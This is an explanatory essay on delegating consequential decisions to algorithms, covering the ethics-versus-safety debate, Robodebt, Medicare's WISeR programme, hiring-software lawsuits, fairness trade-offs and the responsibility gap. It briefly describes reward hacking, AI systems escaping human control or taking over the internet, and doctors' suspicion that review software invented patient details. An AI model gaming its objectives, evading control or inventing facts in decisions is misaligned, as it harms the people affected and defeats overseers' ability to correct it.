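# Delegating decisions to algorithms: present harms, dangerous work and the priority of existential risk

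## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Algorithmic delegation means letting a computer system make a decision, or shape it so heavily that the person who approves it adds little. Welfare agencies, hospitals, employers, lenders and courts all use software in ways that can amount to delegation, and some people lose money, treatment or liberty because a system got their case wrong. A separate worry is that people could permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than today's, or that such systems could cause human extinction. Those who study the two dangers disagree, at times bitterly, about which one governments and researchers should address first. Some of the disagreement is about facts and some is about values, but much of it arises because writers use the same words for different things.

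### One benefit claim, four stages

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman who receives a housing benefit reports a change in her working hours. A program at the welfare agency compares her record with past cases and puts the chance that the agency is paying her too much at 80 per cent. This estimate is a prediction, and software turns it into a recommendation to suspend her payments until she sends more documents. A caseworker makes the decision by opening the file, reading the recommendation and clicking "approve". Execution follows overnight, when the payment system stops the transfer.

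*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because each raises a different question. Whoever runs the model is responsible for the accuracy and fairness of its predictions. A recommendation must have proper grounds, which exclude, for example, an attribute the agency may not use. At the decision stage, the question is whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised judgement and could have overridden it. At execution, the questions are whether the action was authorised and whether the agency can undo it.

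The stages can go wrong separately. Even if the program's estimates are perfectly calibrated, one in five of the people who score 80 per cent is entitled to the full payment. The score doesn't determine whether the agency should stop the money before checking a case or check first. Someone at the agency made that decision earlier, for thousands of claimants at once, by choosing the score above which the software proposes suspension.

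Delegation happens at the third stage, even though the caseworker's name is on the file. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a reviewer at a lender who handles about three hundred proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each over eight hours without breaks. A caseworker at that pace cannot telephone claimants or read their documents. If she would have approved any proposal she was shown, the choice was made at the recommendation stage and her click only confirmed it. The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, when it treated the score itself as the decision where a lender adopts it without further assessment.

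The same click could be a real human decision if the caseworker had thirty files a day, access to the evidence and no penalty for disagreeing. She would then be using the software as advice. Her approval rate alone does not distinguish the two situations, since a careful reviewer would also approve most of a good system's proposals. The difference is whether she catches the bad ones. Newer AI agents can recommend, decide and act on their own decisions, so there may be no click to examine.

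The dispute is about delegating consequential decisions to algorithms, meaning decisions that change someone's access to money, work, care, liberty or safety. Examples include suspending a benefit, refusing bail, rejecting a job applicant and moving a patient down a waiting list. Few people object to delegating the choice of which film to suggest. The software doesn't have to be sophisticated, since a spreadsheet formula can cut off a person's income as effectively as a neural network can. Some cases are hard to classify. Software that ranks job advertisements can prevent some people from ever seeing the well-paid ones, even though it looks harmless.

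### Existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. The AI literature usually describes two ways this could happen. People could cause a catastrophe with the help of AI, for instance by making a new pathogen, or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with human survival and people could be unable to stop it.

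Many writers use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommend this usage in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They acknowledge that philosophers such as Toby Ord also include a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, but observe that the current argument over AI is mostly about extinction. They also show that both sides use terms loosely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of the danger, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them.

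The narrow sense has the advantage that extinction is easy to recognise, whereas people will argue about what counts as a dystopia. But it excludes a world in which humans survive while AI systems hold power permanently, which is an odd omission in a debate about handing over decisions. The wide sense includes that outcome and also allows for accumulative existential risk, which would build up through many smaller harms instead of one decisive event, but a writer who uses it has to name the outcome in question.

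### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

The usual labels for the two sets of concerns are "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed published definitions and found that the labels conflate four separate scales: how capable the AI system is, when its impact occurs, how certain the impact is, and how extreme it is. Sometimes a single author used a different scale for each label. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society already faces, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

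Three examples show that an issue can rank high on one scale and low on another, though their exact placings are open to argument. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves raise the possibility that current systems could cause lasting inequality.

| Scale | A benefit wrongly stopped | Inequality that today's scoring systems entrench | Loss of control to a system far more capable than people |
|---|---|---|---|
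| Capability of the system | Already in use | Already in use | Beyond systems in ordinary use |
| When the impact falls | Within days | Over decades | Disputed, from a few years to many decades |
| Certainty | High | Moderate: a familiar mechanism, an unknown long-run effect | Low, with sharp disagreement among experts |
| Extremity | Grave for the claimant, limited in reach | Large, perhaps irreversible | Affects all of humanity |

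Entrenched inequality involves near-term AI capabilities but has long-term impacts. A field that divides its work into near-term and long-term can easily neglect such a problem. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this had happened, so they focused most of their own research on problems of this kind.

The confusion also leads people to answer claims about how severe a risk is with claims about when it will arrive. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon, and argued from it that such AI was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was attacking, had never assumed that superhuman AI was close.

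The term "long-term" has become especially outdated. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed abandoning it because forecasts of the critical breakthrough had shrunk from decades to, in many cases, less than ten years. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026), though one can doubt that forecast.

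"Near-term" can wrongly suggest that a harm will soon pass. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. "Present harm" is a better term for a harm that AI systems in use today cause or are about to cause, because it indicates when the harm starts without implying how long it will last or how bad it will get.

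### Two research communities

The research community known as AI ethics focuses on fairness and accountability. It grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and its two main conferences both began in 2018. A researcher in this community might test whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. She would look for the cause in the code, the employment history behind the data and the firm that bought the tool, and ask who is accountable for the result.

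AI safety centres on the risk that capable systems will fail or that people will lose control of them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on superhuman AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, turned these concerns into a list of engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot check piece by piece.

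Neither "ethics" nor "safety" describes its camp well. Concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, as Bristow and colleagues note, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people it picks out. Bristow and colleagues criticise the popular stereotypes of the two camps and find one main factual disagreement behind them. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the chance of this in the foreseeable future negligible or zero. The camps also differ in values. Ethics researchers tend to prioritise helping people who are already the most burdened, while safety researchers tend to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations.

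A person can share one camp's moral view and the other's factual view. Someone who cares most about the worst-off, and who also thinks that loss of control is likely within ten years, has a strong reason to work on safety, because extinction would kill the worst-off too. According to Bristow and colleagues, the camps also agree that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same proposals for regulation.

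Safety and ethics researchers do publish separately. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. This figure probably overstates the separation, because 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in their network had keywords from both fields. Combining the separate percentages for safety and ethics gives exactly 83.1 if every author counted is labelled as one or the other, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to the closer field.

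*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides a second count. The researchers collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model grade how far each one dealt with the other field. By this measure, 95.4 per cent did not engage with it. Much of this must be ordinary specialisation, since a paper on bias in loan scoring has little reason to discuss rogue AI. Only 32 papers, fewer than one in a hundred, fell into the category of open confrontation. The researchers also found that the two fields share several concerns, including opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. The hostility that outsiders notice comes mostly from newspapers, open letters and social media.

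### The open dispute, 2023 to 2026

Academics had been writing about the split for years before newspapers covered it. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, described the two sides as "presentists" and "futurists". The dispute became widely known in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who worked on the harms of AI objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded damage the industry was already doing.

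In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give reducing the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the major AI companies signed it, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists with no such commercial stake signed it too.

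The journal *Nature* replied in June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues find two complaints in it. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editorial became a standard reference for the distraction claim that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms.

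The argument intensified again in September 2026. On 9 September, Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned. Within days, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, including offices and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted a coordinated slowdown.

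Critics answered much as they had in 2023. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid known harms, and found it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, was concerned about a different neglected danger, that AI could destabilise economies and societies as it changes how people work and communicate.

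The list of present harms therefore now includes much more than biased or mistaken decisions, and someone can accept that these harms deserve priority without thinking that algorithmic delegation is the worst of them. Whether delegation is wrong, and why, is a separate question. If the woman's housing benefit stops because of a score, the wrong might be the error, the lack of a person who will answer for it, or letting an algorithm decide at all.

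Societies have long let miners and builders risk injury for the benefit of others, and have argued about the consent, pay and precautions that make this acceptable. The dispute is partly about how much of that reasoning applies to a claimant who never agreed to bear the risk of a program's errors. It is also about whether limited money, researchers and political attention should go first to the harms such people suffer now or to reducing the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

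## How people are harmed when algorithms decide

An agency that stops a woman's housing benefit because of a program's score can wrong her in four ways. The score may be mistaken, and the same mistake has then probably affected many other claimants. The program may make such mistakes more often about people like her than about others. The agency may give her no reason she can dispute, and no appeal that is decided before her rent is due. And if every other body she could turn to relies on the same score, they will all refuse her. A remedy for one of these wrongs can leave the others in place. A more accurate program, for instance, would misjudge fewer people, but those it still misjudged would be no better able to find out why.

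### Errors at scale

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover suspected welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with what the person had reported while claiming. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would treat him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, so he would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The government demanded repayment from people in this position unless they could disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

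A caseworker who reasoned this way might wrong a few dozen people before a colleague noticed. Robodebt applied the same reasoning to anyone with uneven earnings, and those are the people who move on and off benefits. When a Federal Court judge approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the government had spent about A$971 million on the scheme to save A$406 million. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

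Robodebt is an unusually clear case because the method itself was wrong and a court record exists. In most current cases the method is secret or the facts are still in dispute.

### How a request moves through WISeR

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, has usually paid for treatment without requiring doctors to get approval first. But in January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one private technology company reviews requests for certain treatments. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that there are 13, including epidural injections for back pain and kyphoplasty, an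 operation on fractured vertebrae. In April, CMS postponed the review of two more to allow time for "operational readiness", according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

The agency had reasons for wanting more checks. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cited estimates that a quarter of American health spending is waste, and a study that linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, wound coverings that WISeR reviews, had risen nearly 700 per cent in two years.

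To request approval, the doctor sends the patient's records to the company, either directly or through the regional contractor that pays Medicare's bills. Software and clinical staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days. If it doesn't, a clinician has to confirm this before the company refuses, and the company has to send a letter explaining the refusal in detail. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health (*WISeR Participant Guide*, 2026). After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss the case with a clinician at the company. The doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval, but then the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

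Software can therefore approve a request by itself but cannot refuse one. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* presents this as a central safeguard and says the agency wants automatic approvals wherever possible. Jeremy Friese, head of Humata Health, the company assigned to Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data supports approval. This figure leaves out every request whose data did not support approval, so it is not an overall approval rate.

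The companies earn money only from refusals. For each one that stands, CMS pays a share of what Medicare would typically have spent:

payment = average spending × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The earlier denial rate is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company gets no credit for savings that Medicare would have made anyway. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 on average and had an earlier denial rate of 10 per cent. The company earns $2,000 × 0.9 × 0.25, or $450, for each refusal before the quality adjustment, and nothing for an approval.

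The multiplier depends on how accurate and punctual the company is, but a low quality score cuts the payment by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, the company would still receive $405 with the worst score. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found these percentages in programme records for which it sued CMS in March 2026.

CMS answers in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that other rules discourage bad refusals. A company loses its fee if the doctor gets the refusal overturned. It can collect only one fee per patient for a given treatment, and it bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company. But if nobody contests a wrong refusal and no audit catches it, the company earns as much from it as from a right one. The regional contractors that ordinarily review Medicare claims have no such incentive to refuse, because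 CMS pays them for what the reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, explains in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

### Delays and denials in the WISeR records

Delay is the best-documented harm. One status report in the roughly 1,000 pages that EFF released in September 2026 mentions a request that had waited 83 days for an answer. In April, the University of Washington's hospitals told the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the programme, that approvals now took 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent care and three days for routine care. Almost 100 of their patients were waiting for epidural injections. One provider in Ohio wrote of watching three patients cry at the bedside because no answer had come about their spinal procedures.

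CMS responded to the delays by ordering Virtix Health, the company for Washington, to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit. The law firm Parker Poe points out in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) that the finding was about timeliness, not the accuracy of the company's AI. Much of the trouble came from a hurried start. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Delegating decisions to an algorithm can therefore harm patients badly even if the algorithm never misjudges them.

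The evidence on wrongful denials is weaker. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. But these figures don't measure how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected overuse, and a company may also refuse a request because the paperwork is incomplete.

Figures from Texas are more suggestive. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reports that EFF's lawsuit cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which companies approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review. If both figures cover the same requests, human reviewers overturned 22 of every 38 initial refusals. The analysis compares this with a 92 per cent approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, but that rate covers a much wider range of treatments.

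Some refusals look like software errors. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a reviewer refused a patient's operation because of numbness, although he had documented four times that the patient had none. A doctor in Arizona requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI systems garbled or invented the details. Friese said he had not heard of such errors. A tired human reviewer could also make either mistake. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, but none appears in EFF's list of the documents released so far. Without such tests, nobody outside the programme can say how often the software is wrong.

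Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre that runs WISeR, says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. GAO decided in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the ban has not become law. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

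### Reasons and appeals that patients cannot use

Patients in WISeR are supposed to get a detailed explanation and a right of appeal. Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026) accompanied the release of another 800 pages of records in October. The letters CMS sent to four of the six companies attracted the most attention, and Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026) describes them. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It wrote to Zyter, in Arizona, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters, and it asked Virtix about letters that were blank or incomplete.

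Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. Even if that is true, a patient who receives a blank letter cannot tell whether a clinician read her file, and her doctor does not know which document to add. Hanson cautions that the letters do not show that anyone lost medically necessary care.

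Appealing is also difficult, because a patient cannot appeal the company's refusal directly. Under rules CMS published in 2025, her doctor must first perform the treatment and submit a bill, and the appeals process opens only after Medicare's contractor rejects it. Someone has to cover the cost in the meantime. A clinic might take that risk for an injection, but many patients and hospitals will not take it for spinal surgery. Resubmitting the request is more practical, and it is free and unlimited, but the case goes back to the company that refused it.

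It is unclear who makes the decision. CMS and the companies say that clinicians do, but doctors suspect that the clinicians follow the software. An engineer who spoke anonymously to Think Global Health claimed that CMS employees make the final determinations and that the AI plays little or no part. GAO, in a passage that Hanson quotes, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Patients need to know who refused them before they can ask who should answer for a wrong refusal.

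Families of two men insured by UnitedHealth sued in 2023 over a program called nH Predict, as Payerchin reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (2023). The program compares a patient with six million others in a database and predicts how much care the patient should need after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, whatever the patient's doctors advised. One of the men, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. He lost several appeals, and he and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care for almost a year until he died.

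In their complaint, the families allege that the program has an error rate of 90 per cent. This widely repeated figure is the share of appeals that patients won. The families say only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, so the figure does not measure how often the program is wrong overall. UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says it uses the program as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed and dismissed the others, but did not decide whether the program caused wrongful denials.

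### Unequal treatment

An algorithm can treat a group worse without any record of who belongs to it. Twenty-six former Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over mass layoffs. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports their allegation that Meta chose whom to dismiss by using AI-powered software that measured productivity and how much each person used AI tools. Someone who had spent three months on medical leave would do badly on both measures. Meta says the claims lack merit and that people made the decisions, not AI.

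Job applicants make a related allegation against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applications. They say it can weed people out by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their work history. They also allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday says the claims are false, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and that they look only at qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. That last statement and the allegation about gaps could both be true, because a tool that ignores disability could still reject an applicant for a gap left by a year of chemotherapy.

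The Workday case began in 2023. The court is still deciding which claims can proceed and has not found that the software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused in June to dismiss the claim about proxies. She also held that California's discrimination law could protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

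Even if the proxies were removed, it would still be hard to say what equal treatment means. Suppose the housing agency's program flags claimants it predicts are receiving too much. Half of the claimants in group A are overpaid, as are a fifth of those in group B. In both groups, the program flags 80 per cent of the claimants who are overpaid and wrongly flags 20 per cent of those who are not.

| Out of 100 claimants | Group A | Group B |
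|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 50 | 20 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Paid correctly but flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

A claimant who has been paid correctly faces the same 20 per cent chance of a false flag in either group, which sounds fair. Yet a caseworker who suspends everyone on the list will be wrong about one person in five from group A and one in two from group B, which does not. The reason is that group B has more correctly paid people for the program to make mistakes about. In terms of odds:

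odds that a flag is right = odds that a member of the group is overpaid × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio on the right is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, for both groups. The odds of being overpaid are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, so the odds that a flag is correct are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 1 in group B.

The agency could demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone in group B. If this cut the false positive rate there to 2.5 per cent and the share of overpaid people caught to 40 per cent, the program would flag ten of every 100 claimants in group B, eight correctly and two wrongly. Flags would then be 80 per cent right in both groups, but a correctly paid person in group A would be eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Flagging the same share of each group doesn't work either. If the program flags 50 out of 100 people in group B, at least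 30 of the flags must be wrong, because only 20 people were overpaid.

This problem came to public attention in 2016, when ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The program's developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that such conflicts are unavoidable in general. In the benefits example, the program can have equal error rates and equally reliable flags only if the groups have the same base rate or it never flags anyone wrongly. Even a perfect program would flag 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other.

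The proofs still allow some systems to be fairer than others. If a program caught 95 per cent of the overpaid and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, 95 per cent of its flags would be correct in group A and 83 per cent in group B, a much smaller gap. The agency can also reduce the harm from wrong flags by telephoning people instead of suspending them. It should also ask where the base rates of 50 and 20 per cent came from. If officials have investigated group A more heavily in the past, they will have found more overpayments there, and the difference in base rates may partly reflect their own choices.

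### The same refusal everywhere

Even an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than people can shut a well-qualified candidate out of every job she applies for, which scattered human errors rarely do. If ten employers judge her independently, and each has a 0.3 chance of wrongly rejecting her, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten instead use one algorithm that has an error rate of 0.2 and gives her the same result each time, that chance rises to 0.2.

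For 1,000 such candidates, employers deciding separately make about 3,000 wrongful rejections, but almost every candidate gets through with at least one employer. The shared algorithm makes 2,000 wrongful rejections, all of the same 200 people. An employer that checked its own results would see an improvement but would not see that those 200 people had nowhere else to apply.

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary algorithm is a nuisance when one employer uses it but a serious moral wrong when a whole sector does, because it then closes off opportunities altogether. Employers can also lose out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all switch to a more accurate shared algorithm than when each keeps its own method.

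Real systems fall between the two extremes. Human employers do not err independently, since many distrust the same accents, ages and career gaps, so the true chance of ten human rejections is well above six in a million. Software from one supplier can also give different answers about the same candidate, because employers set different criteria for different jobs. Some variety in how employers judge candidates also helps a great deal. If five of the ten employers used the shared algorithm and the other five judged independently, the candidate's chance of ten rejections would fall from one in five to about one in 2,000.

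The evidence that errors cluster is fairly strong, though most of it comes from outside hiring. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for recognising speech, images and text. More people got wrong results from every available system than would have if the errors were independent, and improvements to one system seldom helped them. Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

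Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. A shared system that misjudged him would explain the rejections, but so could bad luck in a crowded job market. To find out which, someone would have to compare how the software scored him across employers, and applicants cannot do that themselves.

WISeR comes closer than hiring to having a single decision-maker for everyone. When a patient in traditional Medicare needs one of the listed treatments, the same company reviews the request whichever doctor in the state she sees. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had spent ten hours on the road for one round of injections because of the new approval requirement. He was thinking of going to Kansas, where the programme does not apply.

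## Who is responsible when an algorithm decides

Suppose the woman whose housing benefit stopped was entitled to every payment, and she wants to know who is to blame. The caseworker who clicked "approve" had 96 seconds and followed the software. The agency's director never saw her file. The company that sold the program had told the agency how often the scores would be wrong. Each of them can say, more or less truthfully, that somebody or something else made the decision. Some philosophers think that cases involving learning machines can leave a responsibility gap, where someone ought to answer for the harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

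### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and could have known that it might happen.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine have too little control over its behaviour, or too little knowledge of it.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
4. So there are harms for which nobody can fairly take the blame.

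Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign blame for ordinary machines. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. An operating manual makes the operator responsible in the same way, because she can learn from it what the machine will do and so control it. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adjusts itself to traffic to shorten waiting times. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Some mistakes are also unavoidable, because the lift learns by trial and error.

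The more a program relies on learning, the less control its programmers have. They can read every line of a conventional program and correct the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only run test cases and check the results. If the network keeps learning while in use, those results also go out of date.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considered who should stand trial if an aircraft controlled by an AI system deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. He thought that punishing the programmers, unless they were negligent, would be as unfair as punishing parents for what their adult children do. The officer who sent the aircraft is a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and the officer becomes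 less responsible as the aircraft makes more of the choice itself. Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent, and Sparrow knew of no machine, built or planned, that came close to this. Because he also held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concluded that sending such machines into battle would be wrong.

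That argument applies to fewer machines than people often suppose. Sparrow likened the autonomous weapons of his day to artillery, and thought the responsibility gap would arise with future machines that act on something like their own beliefs and desires. A program that scores benefit claims is much closer to artillery than to those machines. If there is a gap in the housing case, it has to come from the difficulty of prediction that Matthias described or from the number of people involved.

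### Replies to the argument

Whether makers and users know too little to be responsible depends on what they need to know. The agency could not have known that this woman would lose her benefit, but it knew that about a fifth of claimants with her score were entitled to full payment, and it chose to suspend payments before checking. Similarly, a man who drives with bad brakes is not excused because he doesn't know whom he will hit. On this view, people are responsible for the decision to deploy a system even if they cannot foresee its individual errors.

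Matthias considers statistical knowledge only in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This looks like a mistake, because blame for carelessness nearly always rests on knowledge of a risk rather than on a guarantee. His own example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images counts against him. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. That may well have been the right choice, but a healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis can still ask the designers to defend it.

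The argument does not apply to Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, because the scheme used a fixed formula and any official could have found the flaw by checking the calculation by hand.

The deployment reply does not cover every case. Suppose an agency tests a program thoroughly, publishes its error rate, staffs its appeals office, and has good reason to think claimants will do better with the program than without it. Some claimants will still wrongly lose a payment, and it is hard to name anyone who acted badly. This gap in blame is real but familiar. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

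Another reply is that several people can share the blame even if none of them deserves all of it. In the 1980s a radiation machine called Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the causes: software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, but many of those involved could have acted differently, so the problem was how to divide responsibility among them. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke gives Sparrow a similar answer, placing the weapon within the military chain of command.

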